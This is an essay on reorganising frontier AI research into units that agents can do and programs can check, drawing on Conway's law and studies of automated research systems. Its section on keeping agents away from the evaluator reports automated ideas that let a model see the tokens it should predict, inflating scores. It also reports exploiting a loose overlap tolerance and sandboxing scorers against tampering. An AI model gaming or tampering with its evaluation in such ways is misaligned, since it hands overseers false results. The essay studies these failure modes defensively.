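# Redesigning AI research workflows around the strengths of AI agents

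## What would it mean to redesign AI research for AI agents?

Frontier AI research is the work of making the next generation of the most capable AI models, from the first ideas to the full training run. Until recently people did nearly all of it, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now give a growing share to agents, which are AI models that work through many steps by themselves using tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster. Agents do best when the goal is clear, many of them can work at once, and a program can check their output. Much research doesn't meet these conditions. Redesigning it for agents means changing the work so that more of it does, by dividing projects into pieces, writing down what counts as success for each piece, and building programs to check the results.

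How far this redesign can go depends on what tasks the research consists of. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to list them all. Epoch, a research organization that tracks AI progress, modeled the list on O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks. O\*NET's own descriptions are too broad for this purpose. Its entry for computer research scientists begins with analyzing "problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could mean almost anything. Epoch's list has more than sixty tasks in six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses the same list to sort the work of the company's own agents, describes the phases as decide (what to work on, what to continue), design (research ideas and engineering specifications), build (code and datasets), run (training and evaluation runs, hardware), analyze (experiments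 and models) and communicate (findings and decisions).

### One change, from idea to main training run

The history of Muon, an optimizer, illustrates the phases. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's weights, the numbers it learns, after each batch of training text. AdamW had been the usual choice for large language models. Training uses so much computation that a better optimizer is worth looking for, and choosing to look for one belongs to the *decide* phase.

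The *design* came from *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Like other optimizers, Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients, which show how to change the weights to reduce error. For a matrix of weights, this average is a matrix M, which factors as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the strength of M along each of them. Muon drops the strengths and uses approximately O = UVᵀ, so that a few directions cannot dominate the learning. It then updates the weights W by W ← W − ηO, where η is the step size.

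It takes few resources to *build* and *run* a first test of such an idea. Jordan and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW and two other optimizers on a model with 124 million parameters (weights), and reported a gain of more than 30% in sample efficiency, or how much the model learns from a given amount of text. This was a proxy experiment, a cheap, small-scale experiment that stands in for an expensive one on a frontier model.

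At the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon's gains shrank as they trained bigger models on more text. They identified two causes. First, some weights kept growing until they risked exceeding the range that the number format could represent precisely. The researchers fixed this with weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. Second, the typical size of Muon's update depends on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix of A rows and B columns it is √(1/max(A, B)), so large matrices moved too little and small ones too much. The corrected rule was W ← W − η(0.2·O·√max(A, B) + λW), where λ is the strength of the decay and the factor 0.2 brings the updates to about the size of AdamW's.

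The remaining step was integration, which means combining separately produced results into one working model or training run. Large runs spread the optimizer's data over many chips. This is easy with AdamW, which treats each number separately, but Muon needs the whole gradient matrix at once. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote code that gathers the pieces, computes the full update and discards the parts each chip does not need. With these changes, Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training computation, and the team used it to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model.

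The optimizer still needed work before the main run. *QK-Clip* reports that when Moonshot went past 100 billion parameters, the attention logits (the raw scores a model uses to weigh the words of a text against one another) exploded. The team devised another fix and, according to Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), used it to train a one-trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens, or word fragments, without a single spike in the loss, the measure of prediction error. Moonshot published its methods, which is the *communicate* phase, and other labs adopted Muon. *MeqMuon* (2026) gives the settings that DeepSeek-V4 uses.

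Labs have since made this kind of testing routine. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder", a series of models from 365 million to about 36 billion active parameters (those that the model uses for any one token). Researchers train both the current recipe and the proposed change at several sizes, because the benefits of an innovation often shrink as training computation grows. A change that holds up becomes part of the next baseline, and the process repeats. Microsoft measures each change by its "efficiency gain", which is the computation the baseline would need to match the candidate's loss, divided by the computation the candidate used. To estimate the baseline's computation, Microsoft fits its results to a curve, L = A·C^(−α) + E, where L is the loss, C is the computation used in training and E is a floor that more computation does not lower. An efficiency gain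 above 1 is an improvement.

### Units, checks and what suits an agent

One rung of that ladder is a good example of a unit, a piece of research work small and self-contained enough to hand to one agent. It is also a well-specified task, meaning that someone has fixed the goal, the limits and the measure of success before the work starts. Finally, it suits an automatic check, a program that tests whether a unit's result is acceptable or measures how good it is, without human judgment. "Train this model with both optimizers and report the loss" has all these properties, while "Find out what will go wrong at a trillion parameters" has none.

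An automatic check can also be wrong. It might accept a bad result (a false pass), and Microsoft's own figures show how easily this could happen. One variant of its model design had an efficiency gain of 1.03 when the researchers counted arithmetic operations, but only 0.82 when they measured time. A program that checked only arithmetic would have accepted a change that makes training slower. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) gives a subtler example, a proposal to vary Muon's weight decay during training, which had looked better than constant decay. At the smallest model size, about 90% of the advantage disappeared once the researchers had tuned the old method as carefully as the new one. The remaining advantage was real, though, and the share that survived tuning grew with model size, from 10% to 21%. A program that compared untuned scores would have greatly overstated the gain, and one that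 tested only the smallest tuned model might have rejected a useful change.

Units are attractive because agents are easy to copy, do not tire, and work fast. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's heaviest internal users ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by running agents in parallel. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay the Anthropic Institute published in June 2026, describes a test of speed in which a model must make the code that trains a small AI model run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average in April 2026, compared with about three times for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. Anthropic warns against reading this as a speedup of real training, since the multiple depends on how slow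 the starting code was, but the comparison with the human holds for that task.

Agents' weaknesses are also a reason to give them small, well-defined tasks. An agent knows about a project only what it can find or what someone gives it, and its working context is limited, so a small task with its background written out is safer than a large one. Agents are even weaker at judging which goals to pursue. Anthropic asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unprofitable detour. A second model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This weakness matters much less if someone else has already chosen the goal.

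### Does research consist of such pieces?

The decomposition view holds that frontier AI research consists mostly of units about the size of benchmark tasks (the standard problems on which labs test their models), so doing those well amounts to doing the research. Anthropic's essay makes the best recent argument for a similar view. Ideas that change the whole field, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Between them, the essay argues, the field advances mainly by small steps: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". Agents are already very good at that loop, so the pace of progress depends mainly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly the results come back. The essay adds that agents may be able to acquire good taste in problems, and that even without it the gains would compound, because people would focus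 on the small fraction of the work that sets direction and leave the rest to agents.

Critics of this view say that it counts the wrong thing. In interviews for Owen's (2024) *Automation of AI R&D*, eight AI researchers and engineers described high-level planning as taking relatively little dedicated time but being crucial to a project's productivity. A task that fills 5% of the week can determine whether the rest of the week's work was worth doing. Six of the eight thought that AI able to solve the engineering tests then in development would significantly automate research; two objected that real research relies on harder and more open-ended tasks. Epoch similarly criticizes benchmarks for "streetlighting", or measuring whatever is easiest to measure. Fine-tuning a small model is easier to test than coordinating five projects over a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

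Muon's history offers evidence for both sides. It closely fits Anthropic's description, and each repair, once found, took a few lines of mathematics. But the exploding logits appeared only beyond 100 billion parameters. Nobody could have included a check for them in the first small test, because nobody yet knew that they were the problem.

Part of the disagreement comes from running together three different claims:

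- Agents can do the units that exist now.
- Labs can turn more of the work into units.
- The resulting units add up to frontier progress.

In an experiment described in Anthropic's essay, the company gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. The agents could do this unit of research because people had first chosen the problem and devised the scoring, which is evidence, from one case, that an open question can be turned into a unit. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models,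 so the experiment is either evidence against the idea that such units add up to frontier progress or no evidence either way.

It is now hard to dispute that agents can do existing units of work across a wide range of research. In September 2026, OpenAI reported having a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Whether labs can create more of these units depends partly on how they organize research. A lab that succeeds will change its task mix (the proportions of different kinds of task that it does or gives to agents), and it may not need better agents to do so.

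The claim that the units add up is the hardest to establish, because it depends on everything between them. OpenAI describes research as a chain in which a failure at any step can hold back the whole process. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says making a share p of the work s times faster makes the whole only 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If 95% of the work became instant and the other 5% stayed at the old pace, the whole would be 20 times faster. Limited computing power may hold progress back sooner. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. They expected that the computation needed for experiments would probably still hold progress back, even with 900 times the mental labor.

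### An early call for redesign

In January 2025, when agents were much weaker, *Building AI Research Fleets* argued that research was more likely to move toward fleets of specialized agents than toward an "AI scientist" that would take a human researcher's place. The post was written for people working on AI safety, many of whom were waiting for the AI scientist. It drew a comparison with the industrial revolution, which did not produce mechanical craftsmen. Factories instead broke the craftsman's work into specialized, repeatable tasks and then had to invent the management and quality control to go with them. In the fleets the post predicted, agents would lead the projects, and each human would be a kind of middle manager who answered their requests for guidance. Thousands of agents might try slight variations of one approach and nearly all fail, which the post considered an advantage despite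 the apparent waste. It used the term "institutional overhang" to mean that AI's abilities were growing faster than anyone's skill at organizing around its weaknesses.

Their recommendations were modest by comparison. They recommended that individual researchers spend some time each week automating their own tasks and keep their taste sharp by reading human writing from before 2023. Organizations should write good, current documentation, consider moving their code into a single repository so that AI systems can load the context they need, and make one person responsible for automation. They should also tolerate early mistakes and use them to improve quality control. The wider community should study past cases of automation and share the results of its own trials. Everyone should start from existing workflows, not from an ideal picture of automated research.

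The assembly line is an imperfect guide here, because a car factory knows what car it is making before it divides the labor, whereas Moonshot learned what its optimizer needed by watching it fail at each new size. One reader thought the word "fleet" assumed a particular architecture, when the useful automation might be a mixture of scripts, plug-ins and other ordinary tools. Another suggested that humans write the specifications and tests and leave the main code to language models, which is close to the division of labor that automatic checks make possible. A third pointed out that companies define roles expecting people to fill them, so a role reflects the organization's habits more than the need behind it. Epoch similarly warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, which its list of today's human tasks would miss. The tasks a lab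 now sees in its research may partly reflect how it divides up its people. Software engineers know a similar idea as Conway's law, which claims that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structure.

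## Does an organization's structure shape the tasks it sets?

Conway's law comes from a short article by the computer scientist Melvin Conway. The *Harvard Business Review* rejected it because, as Conway later recalled, he had not proved his thesis. The rejection was understandable, since the article consists of an argument and a few anecdotes. The computing magazine *Datamation* published it in April 1968, and Fred Brooks named the law when he cited the article in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a well-known book on software projects. Later researchers collected data, and their results support a weaker version of the law than Conway stated.

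### Conway's argument

Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, starts from the observation that any large design has parts, some of which must work together. Suppose groups X and Y designed parts x and y. If the parts have to exchange something, such as data or fuel, the groups must have agreed on how; otherwise they had nothing to negotiate. A map of which parts connect is therefore also a map of which groups communicated. The two maps are identical when every part has its own group. When one group designs several parts, those parts merge into one point on the organization's map.

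So far this is close to a definition, and Conway concedes in a footnote that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. The claim becomes more substantial when he adds that many different designs could do the same job. Managers have to divide people into groups before the design exists. After that, the groups cannot pursue any design that requires communication between people who have no channel for it, and each further delegation rules out more designs. Conway concludes that organizing a design group already biases it toward some designs.

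Conway's best-known example is a contract research organization that had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language into instructions a machine can run. After making early estimates of difficulty and time, the organization assigned five people to the compiler for the language COBOL and three to the one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. Conway gives no technical reason for those numbers, so presumably each programmer got a phase to write. But a harder job might also need both more people and more phases, so the example illustrates the law but does not test it.

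Conway expected the effect to be worst in large organizations. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred, so managers have to restrict who talks to whom if anyone is to get work done. The product then has gaps where people didn't talk to each other. For this reason he rejected the accounting convention that treats two people working for a year as equal to a hundred working for a week. He thought it might work for peeling potatoes, but in design the two groups would produce different systems, and the pair's system would probably be better.

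### Programs that do the same job

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, looked for pairs of programs that did the same job but came from very different organizations. Some came from open-source projects, in which volunteers with different employers, often in different countries, write code that anyone may read and change. The others came from smaller teams, mostly inside companies, whose members worked closely together. If Conway was right, the volunteers, who rarely met, should have written more modular programs, whose parts depend less on one another.

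The researchers measured this by recording which source files call on which others. If file A uses file C, and C uses file E, a change to E may force a change to A, even though A never uses E directly. Let M be a matrix with a 1 wherever the file in that row uses the file in that column. M² then shows the dependencies that pass through one intermediate file, M³ those that pass through two, and so on. Combining all the powers, and counting each file as dependent on itself, gives a matrix of every direct and indirect dependency. The program's "propagation cost" is the share of cells in this matrix that are not empty, which is roughly the percentage of files that a change to a randomly chosen file could affect. In the paper's worked example, six files have only five direct dependencies, but 15 of the 36 cells are filled, so the propagation cost is 42%.

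| Type of program | Open-source project | Propagation cost | Close-knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32 | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8 | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
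| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The open-source program had the lower propagation cost in every comparison, by a factor of about two to six. The number of direct dependencies does not explain the gap. StarCalc had slightly fewer dependencies for its size than Gnumeric, but they formed longer chains.

Gnumeric's propagation cost was still at least twice that of any other open-source program in the table, so the researchers checked who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes and four people about 70%. The busiest contributor to Apache, an open-source web server with a propagation cost below 1%, had made less than 7%. Gnumeric was in practice the work of a small team, which fits the law. However, the researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the odd result, and they mention that causation could run the other way. A tangled program may drive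 volunteers off because they have to understand so much of it before they can safely change anything.

The same doubt applies to the whole study. People who share an office may connect their parts of a program because asking a colleague is easy. But the founders of an open-source project may also choose a modular design so that strangers can contribute, and volunteers may prefer projects that are already modular. The sample covers only five types of program, which MacCormack and colleagues matched by size without testing whether their functions were equivalent. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that a program's purpose dictates how its parts depend on one another. They also suggest that insiders are poor judges of their own designs, because the commercial managers the researchers worked with almost always believed that their products were highly modular.

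### The mirroring hypothesis

Management scholars call the general form of Conway's law the mirroring hypothesis. It predicts that people whose tasks depend on each other will have ties, such as regular communication, a shared workplace or a common employer, and that people whose tasks don't will have few. It doesn't specify whether the organization shapes the product or the product shapes the organization. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies in industries from software to cars and aircraft. Fifty of these examined only whether ties and dependencies matched in companies or whole industries. Thirty-five (70%) found that they did, 11 (22%) found a partial match and four (8%) found none.

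By contrast, ten of 18 studies (56%) of open collaborative projects, most of them in software, found no match. This is compatible with the matched-pair results because the two measure different things. Open-source code can be more modular than a company's even when its contributors ignore the boundaries between modules. In several projects, the main developers worked throughout the code. In others, people who barely knew each other worked briefly on the same piece.

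They could do this because they coordinated through the code. A developer looks at its current state, changes something, sees what happens, and reverses the change if it did damage. *Coordination without discussion?* likewise found signs that open-source developers coordinate through a shared repository without discussing the work. According to Colfer and Baldwin, this works only if people can easily understand the current state of the work and quickly test changes, and if each person can choose what to do without knowing what the others are about to do. Small contributions meet these conditions best. A small group in frequent contact usually handles the densely connected core of a program.

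Another 64 studies tested whether companies did better when ties and dependencies matched, and many did. But in ten of the studies, companies did badly because they had divided the work before they understood how the parts affected one another. Ford tried to hand suppliers the design and testing of whole sections of its cars and failed, while Hyundai, which did the same thing more slowly, seemed to be succeeding. Chrysler gave a supplier written specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers. The task looked well specified, but the supplier misunderstood some of the specifications and the design failed. The two companies started again, this time with daily phone calls.

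Companies can also organize themselves too closely around their current product. Firms in five studies had done this and could not respond when someone else connected the product's parts in a new way. For fast-changing fields, Colfer and Baldwin recommend "partial mirroring", in which people do narrow tasks but know about much more than those tasks require. All 20 companies or groups of companies that did this performed well, although they warn that scholars tend to study successful firms.

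### Redesigning the work, or the teams

If structure is partly a choice, an organization can change it. Netscape did so with Mozilla, its web browser, after opening the code to outside programmers. They stayed away because the code was too complex, so a team at Netscape reorganized it into more independent parts without changing what the browser did. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* compared both versions with Linux and found that the original was less modular than Linux and the redesigned one more modular. It argues that companies that open up their software will probably fail to attract contributors unless the software has an "architecture for participation".

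Mozilla is the closest precedent here for redesigning research around agents, since Netscape changed the work to suit workers it hoped to have. It is also a counterexample to the strict form of Conway's law, because a close-knit company team produced a highly modular design. Because the browser already worked, the team could see what depended on what and check that the new version did the same things as the old one, which researchers often can't do.

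Managers can also rearrange teams to try to change the structure of the product, which software engineers call the inverse Conway maneuver. Thoughtworks' *Inverse Conway Maneuver* (2014), an entry in the consultancy's guide to software techniques, recommends changing teams to promote the architecture a company wants, and rates the idea as worth trying. A company that wanted a separate payments service would first set up a separate payments team. In *Accelerate*, a book on software delivery, Forsgren, Humble and Kim report that their research partly supports the maneuver.

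Some software companies are now doing this with agents. The trade publication LeadDev's *AI has us asking, does (team) size still matter?* (2026) describes teams at Just Eat Takeaway.com of one product manager, one developer and a swarm of agents. The manager decides what the product should achieve, the developer makes the architectural decisions and the agents do the rest. But a survey in the same article suggests that Netscape's approach is more common. About half of the engineering leaders surveyed said they had changed something to make people or code work better with AI tools. Two-thirds mentioned changes to code, and relatively few mentioned changes to people or processes.

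### Electric motors in old factories

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case that a new tool may achieve little until the workplace changes around it. His 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" was about why computers had done so little for productivity. As History News Network retells it, a steam-powered factory ran a whole production line from one large engine. Owners stacked the floors around the engine, and the belts driving the machines all turned at the same speed. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have seen little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

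At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with electric power but kept the shafts and belts. "Unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor, became common only in the 1920s. It let owners arrange machines to suit the flow of work and use lighter, single-story buildings. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that the energy savings from electrification mattered less than the greater output from the same labor and capital. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the jump in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory.

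A lab that gives every researcher an agent but keeps its projects, meetings and reviews as they were is like a factory that replaced its steam engine and changed nothing else. *Building AI Research Fleets* advised people to start from existing workflows. If this analogy holds, that would be a sensible first stage, but stopping there would be a mistake.

The comparison leaves out two things. First, David blamed the factory owners' delay largely on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", in a passage that *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes. Waiting was often the right decision, as it may be for a lab whose current methods work. Second, an owner who rebuilt a factory could go on making the same goods and count them, but a lab that reorganizes may also change which questions it asks. If it does, a higher count of finished tasks is weak evidence of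 faster progress.

### From products to open questions

Conway thought his argument covered research too. He counted a theory as a system because it consists of smaller theories that must agree with one another and with observations. His example was an airplane crash investigation, which might need separate accounts of the aircraft's path, its radio communications and the damage. If different teams write those accounts and never talk, they are unlikely to find a cause that involves all three.

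The same could happen in an AI lab. The exploding attention logits at Moonshot involved both the optimizer and the part of the model that relates words to one another. In a lab with a separate team for each, both parts might have passed their own team's tests, and neither team would have been responsible for the problem. To this extent, an organization's structure shapes the tasks it sets, because people write tasks about what their team is responsible for.

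But no reorganization would have removed the connection between the optimizer and the logits. Netscape's engineers could remove a dependency between two files by rewriting them, because people had created it. Many dependencies in AI research come from how models learn, and a lab has to discover them before it can work around them. Conway's law describes which designs an organization can produce, but whether an open question can be divided also depends on whether it is "nearly decomposable", Herbert Simon's term for a system whose parts affect one another only weakly.

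Studies of mirroring give some reason to expect trouble in frontier research, which is innovative work almost by definition, because the match between an organization's structure and its product's is clearest when the design is settled. *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis*, which examined 100 components and supply relationships at three air-conditioning companies, found that looser connections between components were associated with less information sharing when the product's architecture was stable. *Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* (2017) found that the match gets worse when engineers do innovative work, because they misjudge where the modules are and attend to the wrong dependencies.

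Colfer and Baldwin describe successful division as a slow process. Designers map the dependencies, find out what causes them, and only then remove some by setting rules for how the parts connect and how to test them. Research on a new method can follow the same course. Once Moonshot knew that the logits could explode, a program could easily watch for it, and a later project could give that job to an agent. A lab can't always define the units of work at the start, because they emerge from the research.

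### When the workers are agents

None of these studies observed AI agents, and Colfer and Baldwin looked only at ties between people. When a machine does a task, they count tending the machine as a person's task and look at that person's ties. Any conclusion about agents drawn from these studies is therefore an inference from why the pattern exists among humans.

Part of Colfer and Baldwin's explanation applies very well to agents. They argue that organizations match organizational ties to technical dependencies because attention and memory are scarce, and that dividing a system into modules means nobody has to understand all of it. An agent's limited context poses the same problem. Agents can also coordinate through a shared repository, as open-source developers do, at least where tests are fast. A proxy experiment may give an answer within hours, but a full training run is too slow and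 expensive for thousands of agents to work by trial and error.

Conway's warning about spare labor also applies to AI agents. He suspected that the most common cause of bad designs was "the availability of a design organization in need of work". A manager with too many programmers had to pay them and find them desks, whereas someone with access to thousands of agents can divide a problem into thousands of pieces in an afternoon, even if the problem doesn't have that many separate parts.

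Other causes of mirroring should be weaker among agents. Human groups defend their designs, managers want bigger budgets, and reorganizing a department is slow and unpleasant. Conway advised keeping organizations lean and flexible, which is hard with people, but a lab can replace one group of agents with another at almost no cost. It could also give the same project to two differently organized groups and compare the results, which companies can rarely afford to do with human staff.

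Partial mirroring is harder to reproduce with agents. The companies that coped best with changing technology had people who knew much more than their own tasks required, and people pick up much of that knowledge incidentally, from old projects and colleagues' complaints. An agent that starts each task with only a written brief will not know about last year's failed run unless the brief mentions it. A lab can give the agent more to read, but that uses up some of the context that the small task was meant to save, and somebody has to guess in advance which facts will matter. The arrangement that suits agents best is therefore close to the strict division of knowledge that served companies badly when their technology was changing. A lab that adopts it will need a person, or an agent with much broader access, whose job is to know how the pieces affect one another.

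## How is a research problem turned into units that agents can do and a program can check?

To turn a research question into work for agents, someone has to replace it with a score that stands for progress. They also build a working baseline and find an experiment small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They put the scoring program where the agents can't change it, set a budget, and give each agent its own copy of the code. Afterwards they rank the results, retest the best ones at larger scale, and merge the ones that still work. Each step can fail in a different way, and several of these failures look like success at first.

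### From a question to a score

Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), reduces a research problem to two functions. The first, `context()`, returns what the language model sees, in this case the baseline code. The second, `value(idea)`, returns a number. A program computes it by applying the idea's changes to a separate copy of the code, running the experiment and scoring the outcome. The search then aims only to increase this number, so anything the number doesn't measure has no influence on the search.

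Yang ran the experiments with colleagues at Stanford, and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also describes them. One problem was to train a small language model faster. The baseline came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest hosted by Keller Jordan, one of Muon's inventors. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model until its loss on unseen text reaches 3.28, and the shortest time wins. Time is an awkward score for an automated search, because a poor idea might take hours to reach the target or never reach it. The researchers therefore trained a model with each idea for 25 minutes and scored the idea by 1 divided by the final loss. They measured the time to 3.28 only for the idea with the best score.

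The other problem was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on math questions. The score was the highest validation accuracy the model reached at any point in a fixed training time. This is a slightly risky measure because a lucky peak counts as much as a lasting gain, though repeating the run will show the difference.

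The usual problem with a baseline is that it is too easy to beat. In the speedrun problem, the best idea cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry on the contest's leaderboard in December 2025 took under 2.1 minutes. The GRPO result is stronger. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, while the best result from students in a Stanford course, who had the same problem and time limit, was 68.8%. Readers need these human results to judge which improvement means more.

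A 25-minute run is a proxy experiment, and so is the single-GPU training that agents try to improve in Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project. An idea may help only at this size, or only early in training. This can't be detected from the score, and Yang lists the risk as the first limitation of the work.

### Keeping agents away from the evaluator

A language model is supposed to predict each token from the ones before it. During early development, several of the ideas changed the model's attention mechanism so that it could see the tokens it was meant to predict. The loss fell and the score rose, though the model had become no better at predicting text. This kind of false pass shows up as a result that is too good.

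The researchers froze the evaluation settings and wrote a function that makes the model predict one token at a time, so it cannot see later tokens. For the GRPO problem, they kept the validation code in a separate file that the system could neither read nor change. Yang calls the resulting measures "unhackable", which is a strong claim given that the check needed these repairs. Locking the file alone would not have stopped the leak, because the fault was in the model being tested, not in the scoring program.

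EurekAgent, a system from Tsinghua University, keeps the evaluator, the program that scores solutions, further from the agents. The agents work inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, and the evaluator runs outside it (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026, *EurekAgent*). An agent can submit a solution and get back a score, but it can't read the evaluator, and the system blocks any attempt to edit the official results.

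Even a hidden evaluator can have a loose rule. One of EurekAgent's tasks was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator tolerates overlaps of up to 0.000001, presumably to allow for rounding. Enlarging every radius in a valid arrangement by half that amount adds 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013 to the sum, and the arrangement still passes. EurekAgent's record of 2.635999 beat the previous best AI result, 2.635986, by the same 0.000013. Both results used the same tolerance, so the scores are comparable, but a margin this small doesn't show that the agents found a better arrangement.

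### Budgets and workspaces

A budget keeps one unit from using up everyone's computing time and makes scores comparable. EurekAgent sets separate time limits for proposing ideas and carrying them out. On the circle problem, these were 20 minutes and 120 minutes, for up to five rounds. An agent can check how much time is left, and the system warns it if the deadline is near and required files are missing. The whole run cost about $11 in model fees. Any fixed limit has the drawback of favoring ideas that produce results quickly.

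EurekAgent gives agents separate workspaces so that they don't overwrite each other's files and so that they develop ideas independently. Agents can read everything from earlier rounds but not each other's work in the current round, because they might all copy the first promising approach. The system also hides the graphics processors (GPUs) until an agent reserves one. Two experiments sharing a GPU would slow each other down, which would distort the scores on a task that rewards speed.

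The two systems differ most in how much an agent does within a unit. In Yang's system, a model writes 50 or 80 ideas per round in plain language. A model then makes ten parallel attempts to code each idea, correcting each attempt up to twice. The first version that fits the baseline code runs once, and if it crashes, the idea gets no useful score. In EurekAgent, one agent reads the ranked results so far and writes up to three hypotheses. Each hypothesis goes to a separate agent, which can debug, resubmit and change direction until its time runs out.

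Yang's approach tests many more ideas, but its scores depend on the quality of the code as well as the quality of the idea. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for its own GRPO ideas, 84% of them ran successfully, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. An idea whose code fails may still be good, but the ranking would not show that.

### Ranking, retesting and merging

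Ranking hundreds of noisy results favors lucky ones. If 80 ideas have no effect and their scores vary at random from run to run, the best will still look about 2.4 standard deviations better than average. The remedy is to run the leaders again. Xin and colleagues did this for a task to speed up a GPU program, with three warm-up rounds and ten measured rounds in random order. Their top four solutions all beat the best human entry they retested, so that conclusion is fairly safe. The order of the four is less certain, because first and second place switch depending on whether one compares medians or means.

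Ranking can also narrow the search. Yang's system began by devoting half of each new batch to variations on ideas that had beaten the baseline and half to new ideas, then gradually shifted toward variations. With this method, Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving. Si and colleagues also used the scores as a reward to train the model that wrote the ideas. The average score rose but the best score didn't, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement. Tracking only the average would hide this problem. A higher average alone is nearly useless for research, because a lab needs one excellent idea much more than a batch of decent ones.

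The winners then need a test at larger scale, which Yang's experiments did not include. In the best GRPO recipe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed two standard parts of the method, one of which limits how far a single update can move the model, and then tuned the settings precisely. This worked for a 1.5-billion-parameter model in a short run, but a lab would want to see it work on something like Microsoft's scaling ladder before removing that safeguard from an expensive run.

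The last step is to merge the successful changes, which creates new combinations to test. Claude Opus 4.5's best speedrun recipe combined changes to the model's design, new settings and an average of the weights from different points in training. The system scored this combination as a single idea. That is the right approach, because two changes that each help may interfere with each other. But there are more than 1,000 ways to combine ten successful changes, and a lab can test only a few of them at full size.

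### Sharing out the Linux kernel

Some jobs have a good check but can't be divided among agents, because the check gives only one result for the whole job. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini ran into this problem and got around it. He asked sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch, without internet access. The goal was to compile the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

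No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software Git made the second choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its task file. A new session then started with no memory of the last one, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes in the project.

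At first the work was easy to divide, because compiler test suites contain hundreds of independent tests and each agent could pick a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to get it to compile a different small open-source program. When they moved on to the kernel, having 16 agents stopped helping, because every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

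Carlini's solution used GCC, an established compiler that already builds Linux correctly. A compiler can process the kernel's many source files one at a time, so a new test program compiled most of them, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its files correctly. If it broke, at least one of those files had triggered a bug, and the program could compile some of them with GCC instead and try again. Halving the number of files left to check each time would find one problem file among 1,000 in about ten builds. The 16 agents had different files, so they found different bugs and could all work at once.

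GCC supplied a working version of everything outside the piece under test, so each agent could trace a failure to its own files. It didn't show the agents how to write a compiler. This method missed some pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, and finding those took another round of searching.

An AI lab with a training recipe that already works can do something similar. It can replace one component, leave the rest unchanged, and attribute any failure to the replacement. But the lab has no working recipe to fill GCC's role for a model larger than any it has trained.

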